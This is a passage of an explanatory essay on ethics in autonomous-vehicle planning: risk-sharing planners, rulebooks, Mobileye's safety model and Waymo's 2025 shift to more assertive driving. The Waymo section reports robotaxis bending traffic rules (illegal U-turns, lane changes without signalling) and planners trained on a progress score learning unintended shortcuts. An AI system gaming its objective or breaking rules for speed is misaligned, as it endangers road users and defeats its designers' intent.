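Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving situations on city streets, country roads and motorways. Some reproduce recorded traffic, and others are artificial and deliberately dangerous. They are hard enough that the winning planners in two phases of a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36% and 50% of the scenarios. The results can be used to compare planners, but not to predict how many people a planner would hurt on real roads.

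The group compared its "ethical" planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard one with no risk term. It looked at the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each type of road user, since nearly all the others were close to zero. Compared with the standard planner, the ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone. The vehicle's own risk was similar under both, but the risks to other people, especially unprotected ones, were significantly lower under the ethical planner.

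Geisslinger's dissertation reports the harm from collisions that occurred in the simulation. Its ethical planner uses weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm, which were the average preferences of 247 people in an online survey. In the table, the harm to people in other vehicles is the dissertation's total for all other road users minus the harm to unprotected road users.

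| Planner | Vehicle's occupants | People in other vehicles | Unprotected road users | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

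The ethical planner caused less than half as much harm to unprotected road users as the selfish one. Harm to the autonomous vehicle's occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, so two-thirds of the additional harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in an autonomous vehicle. Geisslinger describes only part of this change, the shift of harm from unprotected road users to the autonomous vehicle.

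Most of the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists came from counting their risk at all. The planner that minimised only average risk did nearly as well for them as the ethical one (1.58 against 1.50) and had the lowest total harm. The planner that minimised only inequality protected them best, but compared with minimising average risk, it raised the harm to the vehicle's occupants by 5.42 and reduced the harm to everybody else by just 0.08, which looks very much like levelling down. The planner that considered only the worst harm did more damage to unprotected people than the selfish planner did, even though its principle is meant to protect the worst-off. Because it ignores probabilities, it can accept a near-certain injury to avoid a remote chance of a slightly more severe one.

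These totals come from few collisions, and Geisslinger gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The vehicle's own total is also inflated, because the vehicle could crash into fixed objects or the edge of the road, while all the other road users followed predetermined paths and could not.

The ceiling on risk reduced total harm more than sharing the risk did. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced the total by 2%. Adding a ceiling of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced it by a further 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00, and left its division between the groups largely unchanged. When Geisslinger tightened the ceiling to one in a million, the total rose to 12.73. He attributes this to the simulated traffic, which, as in the first version of NAVSIM, cannot react when the vehicle slows or stops. On a real road other drivers would probably brake,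 so the best ceiling may well be lower than the simulation suggests.

For the same reason, the group could not test the responsibility term, so the most contentious part of the formula has no evidence behind it. If other road users never respond to the vehicle, only the vehicle can avoid a collision.

### Principles that oppose each other

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the Munich paper in February 2023 and a critical response, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023), later that year. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), a paper on risk by engineers in Eindhoven and Ingolstadt, summarizes the debate as a two-part objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that those principles directly oppose each other in certain situations. The Munich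 team does not appear to have published a direct reply.

They hardly dispute that the principles conflict, though, and Geisslinger's dissertation constructs cases to show it. In one, either two people are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm, or one of them has a 10% chance of a very slight injury and the other is safe. Equality alone favours the first option, since both people then face the same risk. In another, the choice is between certain moderate injuries and a 50% chance of the worst possible injuries. The worst-harm principle favours the first option, while average risk and equality both favour the second. Geisslinger argues from such cases that the principles should be combined, because each can correct the absurd results of another.

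The conflicts also arise in simulated driving. For each pair of the three principles (average risk, equality and worst harm), the trajectories they preferred ended more than 15 metres apart after two seconds in some scenarios. In most scenarios, though, an observer would hardly notice whether the vehicle was running the selfish or the ethical planner, and the differences in harm came from small changes in its path.

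Conflict between the principles is a weak objection to combining them in a weighted sum, since engineers use such sums to balance conflicting goals like speed and comfort. It is harder to say whether the principles still make sense apart from the theories that justified them. The worst-harm term is the clearest case. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over their whole lives. He thought it reasonable to concentrate on the worst outcome when people choose those institutions without knowing what position they will occupy or how likely each position is. The Munich planner, however, estimates the probability of every collision. It uses those estimates in its other three terms but ignores them in the worst-harm term, and Rawls's argument doesn't justify ignoring them.

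Combining the principles also requires a justification for how much weight each one gets, which the principles themselves don't provide. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to set the weights, so they turned to a survey. Other engineers avoid weights by ranking rules in order of importance, as the Munich planner does with its four levels of trajectories.

### Risk as other road users would judge it

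Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the autonomous vehicle's point of view. They describe an autonomous vehicle that overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and then pulls in ahead of it. The autonomous vehicle's sensors have tracked the car throughout, so its estimate of the risk is low. The people in the slower car did not know the vehicle was there, so for them the manoeuvre is a dangerous surprise.

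They argue that risk can differ between two road users because a collision may hurt one more than the other, and because one may know less about what the other will do. They claim that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. This is too strong, since the planner's harm model uses the masses of both parties and has separate curves for protected and unprotected people. In the example of the car and the pedestrian, a single possible collision produces two very different risks. But they are right about the difference in knowledge, because the planner uses only the vehicle's uncertainty about other people and applies the resulting collision probability to both sides.

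To test whether this matters, Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise any one of three risk costs:

- The egoistic cost is the risk of a collision with each other road user as the vehicle estimates it for itself, averaged over those road users.
- The altruistic cost is the corresponding average of the risks that the vehicle poses to them, as each would estimate it.
- The collective cost is half the sum of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

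The Munich planner keeps only the highest risk, whereas each of these costs sums the risks over the whole planning horizon, with less weight on later moments if the designer chooses. The planner that uses these costs adds the chosen one to penalties for leaving its intended path or speed. To estimate risk from another driver's point of view, it assumes that the driver expects the vehicle to follow its actual plan but is not certain that it will. The more uncertain the driver is assumed to be, the more space the vehicle has to leave.

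The group simulated 683 scenarios from CommonRoad, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs (at low, moderate and high uncertainty). Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost increased the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%.

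The altruistic cost function did worst overall. It exposed the vehicle to much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost function did. At the T-junctions, with high uncertainty, the altruistic vehicle covered 46.4 metres on average, against 52.3 for the egoistic one, and was closer on average to the nearest road user (3.6 metres against 4.1). The Munich group had already left altruism out of its planner because an altruistic rule, like a selfish one, treats the vehicle's own passengers differently from everyone else. The group wanted rules that somebody could accept without knowing which person they would be.

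The choice of costs changed how the vehicle drove in individual scenarios. In one left turn at a T-junction, much like the invented turn earlier, the egoistic vehicle went before the other traffic arrived, while the collective and altruistic vehicles waited. Such waiting delayed passengers little on average, since the collective vehicle travelled only about 1% less far than the egoistic one across all the T-junctions. Considering other people doesn't always make a vehicle more timid. In a merge, the collective vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap behind them when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as socially acceptable driving, and it resembles how considerate human drivers hold back until they are sure that somebody has noticed them.

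The collective cost gave the lowest overall risk, but this result is less impressive because Tolksdorf and colleagues measured overall risk with the collective cost itself, which gave a planner that minimised it an obvious advantage. The trade-off between the vehicle's risk and other road users' risk is more informative, but the percentages have different bases, so an 8% increase in the vehicle's risk and an 8% fall in somebody else's may be very different amounts.

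There is also some doubt about what the altruistic cost measures. A collision between two cars happens to both, so if the drivers assign it different probabilities, they have different information about the same event. A planner still has good reason to take another driver's uncertainty into account, because even a safe manoeuvre can harm that driver by alarming them, and an alarmed driver may brake or swerve and cause a crash. But the simulated drivers could not react, because their movements were fixed in advance, and the group reported calculated risks, not collisions. The experiment shows that a vehicle can reduce the risk that others would estimate, with little disadvantage to itself, but not whether they would be safer.

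The uncertainty levels are another weak point. Hardly any models predict how a vehicle looks to other road users, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels by hand and gave everybody in a scene the same one. A driver with a clear view of the vehicle was therefore as uncertain about it as a driver who had it in a blind spot, so the simulations could not reproduce the situation that motivated the study.

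Tolksdorf and colleagues also found a problem that affects the Munich results. Both planners use a prediction network that the Munich group developed. The network often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction. Tolksdorf's group substituted a simpler forecast whenever a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration. Geisslinger describes no such safeguard, and every risk in his planner depends on the network's predictions.

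All of this evidence comes from simulation. When the journal paper appeared, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would test the software on the street with its research vehicle EDGAR. Road tests would include other drivers' reactions, which neither group could simulate. But they would also make it much harder to measure whether the planner shares risk fairly. Serious collisions are rare, so a single vehicle would have to drive for a very long time before researchers could compare the harm to cyclists and passengers.

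## Ranked rules instead of weights: passing a cyclist across a solid line

Engineers can rank the rules of driving instead of weighting them, which avoids having to decide how many seconds of delay a near miss is worth. The planner satisfies the most important rule as far as it can and uses the others only to choose among the trajectories that remain. Overtaking a cyclist is a good test of this approach because it is common and people's interests can conflict even when nobody is in serious danger.

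Suppose an autonomous vehicle with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road (the numbers are invented). Traffic normally moves at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, and the cyclist is riding at half that speed. For the next 900 metres, a solid line separates the two lanes, and the law forbids drivers to cross it. The opposite lane looks empty. Four cars, each carrying one person, are queuing behind the vehicle.

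If the vehicle obeys the law and keeps its distance from the cyclist, it reaches the end of the solid line after two minutes instead of one. The passenger loses a minute, and so does anyone in the queue who would otherwise have got past. The vehicle could pass within its own lane, but that would leave the cyclist only 80 centimetres of room. Or it could cross the line, which would give the cyclist plenty of room and save time, but would be illegal and put the vehicle in the path of any oncoming driver. Many human drivers would cross, and Waymo's cars sometimes cross double yellow lines in San Francisco.

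### What eighteen experts said

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a similar case to 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The researchers contacted 35 people, found through their own professional networks and referrals. In online interviews, the experts worked through a questionnaire at their own pace while a researcher mostly listened.

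The experts first answered open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video of a vehicle approaching a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The vehicle's passenger had an important meeting to get to, and the opposite lane was empty.

Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers to the open questions into thirteen kinds of reason, among them safety, obeying the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, emissions and local driving norms. In the cyclist case, experts often used the same reason to support opposite conclusions. One thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre, while another thought it disrupted traffic and so created risk. Three experts pointed out that a cyclist may find a car following closely stressful, so waiting is not necessarily the considerate choice.

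The researchers asked experts what would happen next, but some also said what should happen. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. At least six thought it should overtake, even though this would break the law. Several of those who only predicted that the car would overtake expected the person inside to take over the driving, which cannot happen in a robotaxi with no driver.

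Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. A vehicle should always put safety first. When strict obedience to the law would prevent legitimate goals such as comfort, efficiency or lower emissions, it should act pragmatically, provided that safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law should remain the default, with carefully limited exceptions when it conflicts with something more important. The guidelines do not fix the order of priorities below safety. The researchers observe that the experts changed their priorities with the situation, and regard this as a difficulty for any fixed hierarchy.

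Interviews like these can bring out considerations an engineer might miss, such as the cyclist's discomfort at being followed, but they cannot establish how many people hold a view. All but one of the participants worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and the researchers did not select anyone to speak as a cyclist. The coding of the answers is also uncertain in places. The researchers count one expert among those in favour of overtaking but later describe the same person as a believer in strict rule-following. They asked directly in the questionnaire whose intentions should matter most and which manoeuvre was best, but left those answers for a later paper.

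### How a rulebook works

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) present a way to state such priorities exactly. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, and used it on the company's cars.

A rule here is a function that takes a possible outcome, including everyone's movements, and returns a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might return the number of seconds spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed, and a rule against harming people might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The degree of violation matters because sometimes every possible outcome breaks a rule, and the vehicle must still choose one.

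A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One rule may rank above another, two may share a rank, or the rulebook may leave their order open. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if it meets this condition:

for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, some higher-ranked rule exists that *x* violates less than *y* does

A lower rule can therefore never outweigh a higher one, however large the difference on the lower rule. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, this is called a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words the same way. The second letter of a word affects its position only among words that share the first letter.

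Rulebooks can leave some priorities open by design, so that a regulator can fix the few that matter most and let each manufacturer settle the others. A trajectory is then optimal if no other trajectory beats it, and there may be several optimal trajectories. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, proves that any trajectory that does better than an optimal one on some rule must do worse on another rule of no lower priority. If the rulebook ranks no rule above another, this condition is Pareto-optimality, applied to rules instead of people.

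### Ranking the rules for the cyclist

Four rules are enough for the cyclist case: do not collide, leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres of clearance, do not cross the solid line, and make progress. The table lists the rule violations for each of the three manoeuvres, assuming that none leads to a collision.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Missing clearance | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
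| Follow the cyclist | 0 | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Pass across the line | 0 | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

With the rules in the order just given, all three manoeuvres tie on collisions. The clearance rule then eliminates squeezing past, and the solid-line rule eliminates crossing the line, so the vehicle follows the cyclist. Progress doesn't affect the choice because only one manoeuvre is left when the planner reaches that rule.

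The vehicle crosses the line if the order is clearance, progress, solid line, and squeezes past the cyclist if the order is solid line, progress, clearance. With collisions ranked first, there are six ways to order the other three rules, and each manoeuvre is optimal under two of them. Ranking removes the need for weights, but the order determines whether the people waiting, the cyclist or anyone coming the other way is worse off.

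A partial order of the rules may not give a single best action. Suppose a regulator ranks clearance above progress but does not rank the solid line against either. Following the cyclist is then better than squeezing past, but neither following nor crossing the line is better than the other, so the manufacturer may choose between them.

Censi and colleagues ran a planner on a similar problem, a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary and left enough room when clearance ranked higher. Stopping behind the obstacle was never best, because both rulebooks ranked a rule against blocked paths above clearance and lane keeping. A slow cyclist doesn't block the path in this sense, so the same rulebook could let a vehicle cross the line for a parked van but not for a cyclist.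 Somebody has to decide how slow a cyclist must be to count as an obstacle. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed said that British law sets such a threshold by allowing drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour.

### The price of a strict ranking

When rules are ranked, any gain on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the solid line ranks above progress, the vehicle therefore stays behind the cyclist however long the delay. If the line were nine kilometres long, the vehicle would stay behind for an extra ten minutes rather than cross it for even a tenth of a second.

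The problem is worse at the top of the list. Suppose that the first rule measures the probability of a collision instead of recording whether one happens. Two trajectories almost never have exactly the same probability, so this rule alone would determine nearly every decision. If following carried a risk of two in ten million and crossing a risk of three in ten million, the vehicle would follow. If revised estimates reversed these risks, it would cross. The law, the cyclist's comfort and the delay would not affect either decision.

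Censi and colleagues give a more troubling example, although they present it as an advantage. A vehicle is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two cars appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It cannot stop in time. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the vehicle has more room to slow down before hitting a car. If avoiding collisions for which the vehicle would be at fault takes priority over avoiding other collisions, it stays in its lane and hits the car driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

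There is a case for this, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong. But because this rulebook's ranking is strict, the car would accept any increase in the speed of one crash to avoid being at fault for another. The Munich planner's responsibility term, by contrast, only reduces a weight.

No single ranking of the rules seems to suit every road, either. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving under ranked rules, sorts its rules into groups such as safety, keeping to the road, predictability and comfort. It ranks the groups only as a baseline, because different situations require different priorities.

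### Thresholds and ties

The usual remedy is to stop counting a violation once it is small enough. The clearance rule already does this, since it treats 1.5 metres and 3 metres as equally good. Wongpiromsarn extends the idea to every rule, using a threshold on risk:

counted violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The risk can be an average, a worst case or something in between, and each rule can have its own measure and threshold. All trajectories below a rule's threshold count as equally acceptable under that rule, so the planner doesn't over-optimise it and lower-ranked rules can decide between them. With a threshold of one in a million for collisions, following and crossing would count as equally safe in the example above. The threshold resembles the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner.

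Safety no longer decides between following the cyclist and crossing the line, but the solid-line rule still does. Suppose the regulator also tolerates up to five seconds across the line. Crossing for four seconds then counts as no violation, so following and crossing tie, and the vehicle crosses because it makes more progress that way. If passing took 5.1 seconds, the vehicle would follow, however long the delay. To choose five seconds instead of two or ten, the regulator has to weigh the time people would save against the danger they would create, which is the comparison that ranking was supposed to avoid.

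A threshold also has to be a fixed number, because ignoring small differences between trajectories, such as any difference in clearance below 15 centimetres, can leave the planner with no best choice. Suppose that passing with 1.5 metres of clearance means waiting 20 seconds, 1.4 metres means waiting 10 seconds, and 1.3 metres means not waiting at all. The planner ranks 1.4 metres above 1.5, because the clearance is nearly the same and the delay is shorter, and it ranks 1.3 above 1.4 for the same reason. But it ranks 1.5 above 1.3, because a 20-centimetre difference is too large to ignore. Wongpiromsarn proves that rulebooks with fixed thresholds cannot produce such circular rankings.

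Another remedy is to give two rules the same rank. This settles the choice between two trajectories only when one is at least as good as the other on both rules. Otherwise, Censi and colleagues allow developers to merge the two rules into a weighted sum. In one of their experiments, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and the weight in the merged rule determined its path. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) accordingly treats the ordinary weighted formula as a rulebook in which every rule has the same rank.

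In the cyclist example, giving the solid-line rule and progress the same rank means they have to be weighted against each other again. If each second across the line counts as *w* seconds of delay, crossing for 4 seconds counts as 4*w* seconds, while following the cyclist delays the vehicle by 60, so the vehicle crosses when *w* is below 15. As in the left-turn example, including the delay to the four people behind multiplies that threshold by five, to 75.

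Rulebooks still improve on one long weighted sum because they weigh rules against each other only when people regard them as comparable, and because anyone can trace a decision to the rule that settled it. nuTonomy's working version had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. The only priority they considered beyond dispute was putting human safety first. They argued that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after a public debate.

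### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a limit, not an optimum

A rulebook compares all outcomes, including bad ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, propose a narrower model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines what a vehicle must do to avoid causing a crash. Any planner that stays within those limits may optimise whatever its designers like. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and notes that the boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts.

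Under the model's five principles, a vehicle must not hit someone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not take the right of way when others have not given it, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly reject a stricter principle, that a vehicle should never make anyone else adjust. A vehicle that changed lanes only when nobody had to slow down would obstruct traffic in most places.

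The first principle becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at *B* while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

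Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The gap is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or 25.7 metres. A human driver who follows one second behind leaves only 15 metres, which gives no room to spare if the driver takes a full second to react and then brakes as hard as the car ahead.

If the gap becomes too small, the vehicle may do anything during its response time except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle that always responds this way will never run into the car ahead, provided that car does not brake harder than *B* or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. When several cars are nearby, the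 vehicle calculates the acceleration limit each one imposes and follows the strictest. It doesn't need weights, because the designers chose definitions whose requirements never contradict each other.

If *B* is infinite, so that the car ahead might stop dead, the gap grows to 39.8 metres. If the vehicle can count on braking at 8 m/s² itself, the gap shrinks to 9.7 metres, which is less than the human driver leaves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger *B* makes the guarantee more reliable and the driving more timid, and they want regulators to set the values. Longer gaps can also greatly reduce the number of cars a lane carries. If every car were 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed would carry about 1,800 cars an hour with gaps of 25.7 metres and about 2,800 with gaps of 15 metres.

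The model also has a separate formula for cars approaching each other, which applies when the vehicle crosses the solid line. Suppose the vehicle and an oncoming car are both travelling at 15 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², but under the model, the oncoming driver needs to brake at only 3 m/s² because they are on the correct side. The safe distance is then about 90 metres. Passing the cyclist takes four seconds, during which each car covers 60 metres, so the vehicle needs to see about 210 metres of clear road before it pulls out. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see that far.

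### When another driver cuts in

A gap of 25.7 metres may tempt a driver in the next lane to move into it. Suppose a car travelling at the same speed does so, leaving the autonomous vehicle a gap of 10 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first define the required response for a single lane, where nobody can cut in, and add other definitions for sideways movements. A vehicle that applied the single-lane response here would wait half a second, then brake at 4 m/s² for almost a second, slowing from 15 to about 11.5 m/s before the gap was safe again.

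The driver who cut in gains a place, while the passenger feels the braking and everyone behind has to slow down. As the vehicle returns to its earlier speed, it has to open up another 25.7 metres, and a second driver may move in. If a driver leaves it 20 metres, which is more than most people would expect in busy traffic, the rule still requires braking at 4 m/s², though only for about a third of a second. The rule requires the same braking rate however small the violation. A planner with a weighted formula could ease off gradually and accept a short gap for a few seconds, but it would lose the guarantee during that time.

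The autonomous vehicle bears this burden even when another driver is at fault. Under the second principle, a driver who cuts in recklessly is to blame for the danger, but the fifth principle still requires the vehicle to avoid the crash if it can. Drivers who learn that autonomous vehicles always make room can take advantage of them, much as pedestrians might by stepping into the road.

### Breaking a rule to avoid harm

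Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, ask when a vehicle should break a traffic rule for safety. Human drivers already use discretion, and they usually go unpunished if they slightly exceed a limit or briefly cross a line when no police officer is watching. An autonomous vehicle records its own speed and position, so the authorities could identify every breach and would have to decide which ones to excuse.

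Reed and colleagues draw on informal conversations with experts and the published replies to a Law Commission of England and Wales consultation on automated driving, which had 178 respondents. Some respondents would never allow a vehicle to speed. They feared any tolerance would become the new limit, and argued that drivers should not begin a manoeuvre they can complete only by speeding. Others would allow speeding to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, or to keep pace with surrounding traffic. Some suggested limiting it to five or ten seconds. Nobody wanted vehicles to go much faster than the limit, or to speed because a passenger asked.

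Keeping pace with traffic is the hardest of these cases. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway where the limit is 65 miles per hour but most people drive at 80. Either obeying the limit or matching the traffic may increase the risk of a crash. A rulebook that ranks safety first would require the vehicle to exceed the limit if that were safer, but the vehicle would then be following a norm that contributes to the danger.

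The consultation also asked whether autonomous vehicles should ever mount the pavement. A minority of respondents would never allow it, because children, elderly people and people with disabilities may be unable to get out of the way. Most would accept it to avoid a collision, but only as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third to keep traffic moving. Others replied that one cannot trade safety for convenience.

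Under the strictest of these views short of an outright ban, a vehicle may break a rule only to avoid a collision. In a rulebook, avoiding collisions would rank first, obeying the law second and everything else lower, so the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist. The case for this view is strongest for the pavement, because pedestrians rely on the kerb to keep cars away and gain nothing when a car mounts it to save time. The case is weaker for a solid line beside 210 metres of visibly empty road. The view also requires a definition of avoiding a collision, since some of the experts in the cyclist study thought that following slowly creates danger by disrupting traffic. Letting a vehicle cross the line to reduce such indirect risks could permit much ordinary overtaking, but limiting the exception to immediate threats would require the vehicle to ignore risks that may be real.

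Reed and colleagues propose that governments define "ethical goal functions", formulas that score a vehicle's behaviour according to values that the public has debated and accepted. The vehicle would calculate whether exceeding a speed limit or mounting a kerb gave the best score in the circumstances. An international body would set the framework, and each country would choose its own values and revise them as evidence accumulated. Manufacturers could still make one car sportier than another within those limits, but owners could not alter the function. Reed and colleagues reject both a fixed list of exceptions and leaving the decision to manufacturers. They argue that no list could cover every situation and that a system trained on examples of driving does not learn the reasons behind them.

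This would make the objective public, which neither Waymo's nor Tesla's is at present, but the objective would still be hard to write. Reed and colleagues want safety to be the primary goal, ahead of comfort and travel time, and report that everyone who voted in an online poll at a conference agreed. If safety always came first, though, the vehicle would accept any delay for the smallest reduction in risk. Otherwise, the function would need a weight or a threshold. Reed and colleagues propose neither, and note that ethicists, lawyers and legislators have yet to produce such a function.

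## Waymo's change to more assertive driving in San Francisco

Waymo has never published an objective function, but in 2025 it made its robotaxis drive more assertively and gave some of its reasons. The change altered the balance between the interests of its passengers and those of other road users.

### What changed in 2025

For years, Waymo's cars were extremely deferential. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal report, Bindley (2025) recalls that if a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited. It also reliably let in drivers trying to get around a car turning left. In a radio interview, WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley added that when cars tie at a four-way stop, the more assertive driver usually goes first, regardless of which car is on the right.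 Always waiting there is legal, but it doesn't follow the local driving norm.

In June 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Waymo's cars were driving more assertively in San Francisco. According to a summary by the local news site SFist (2025), William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took the newspaper on a ride to observe the change. One new behaviour was a rolling start at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. SFist remarks that most human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing different behaviours to make trips less frustratingly slow.

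By December, Bindley had gathered many more accounts, including quick starts at green lights and two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel. The table separates what Waymo confirmed from what others reported.

| Behaviour | Who described it | Waymo's position |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive driving in general | Riggs, riders and other drivers | Confirmed as deliberate |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Waymo | Confirmed as deliberate |
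| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian has passed the front of the car | The pedestrian | No comment on the incident |
| Passing closer to other cars than a human driver would | A frequent rider | No comment on the incident |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Bindley | No comment on the incident |
| Making an illegal U-turn | Two police officers | An operator apologised to the officers |
| Rolling through a stop sign | A resident, repeating a friend's account | Cars are designed to stop fully |

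The last account is the weakest because it is second-hand. In contrast to these accounts, a Lawfare writer described a "prissy" driver that stopped completely at every stop sign, though that ride may have predated the change. Waymo's cars had by then driven 100 million miles without a human driver across five cities, so a handful of incidents cannot show how common these behaviours were.

The developers had decided before that their cars were too cautious. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, and ten years earlier Fortune (2015) reported that Google was teaching its cars to creep forward at stop signs and pause less often. Until then the cars had braked for even minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line. Human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, and Fortune suggested that overcautious driving might explain this. The human drivers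 may simply have been inattentive, but if the cars' caution did contribute, a score like NAVSIM's would barely reflect it.

### The company's reasons

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded its service in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Disruption to traffic affects everybody on the road, while the expansion mainly matters to Waymo and its customers, but both are reasons for a robotaxi to drive more assertively when it is holding up a street.

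Ludwick also argued that the rules of the road can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, a human driver goes around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. In rulebook terms, Waymo, rather than a regulator, has ranked the rule against obstruction above the rule about the line in this situation, at least when the way is clear.

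This argument works for the truck but not for most of the other incidents. No traffic rule required the car in San Bruno to make a U-turn where a sign forbade it, and signalling before a lane change obstructs nobody. In these cases, Waymo's software either made mistakes or gave some weight to saving time at the expense of a rule. According to Bindley on WRVO, Waymo said it had not set out to make its cars bend rules. This could still have happened unintentionally, because a planner trained to make better progress may learn to do so in ways its designers did not intend, as several planners trained on NAVSIM's score did.

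Waymo's two managers describe the change differently. Ludwick says the cars make common-sense decisions involving trade-offs. Margines says the company expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting customers to their destinations in a reasonable time, but did not find one. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* explains that the human specialists who drive the cars to train them had both goals. Margines concluded that an assertive driver is more predictable and blends in better. He told the Chronicle that Waymo's data showed the cars had become safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

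Both managers could be right, because a change might reduce crashes overall and still make particular people worse off, such as a driver who used to go first at every tie. Margines's account may also help explain the new style. If specialists demonstrated how to balance the law against trip length, some of the assertiveness may come from imitating their driving. The trade-off would then depend on their judgement as well as on any written weights.

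### Reactions from riders, pedestrians and police

Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, was pleased with the change. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, after once sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture from it. She told Bindley that they now manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass other cars so closely that it startles her.

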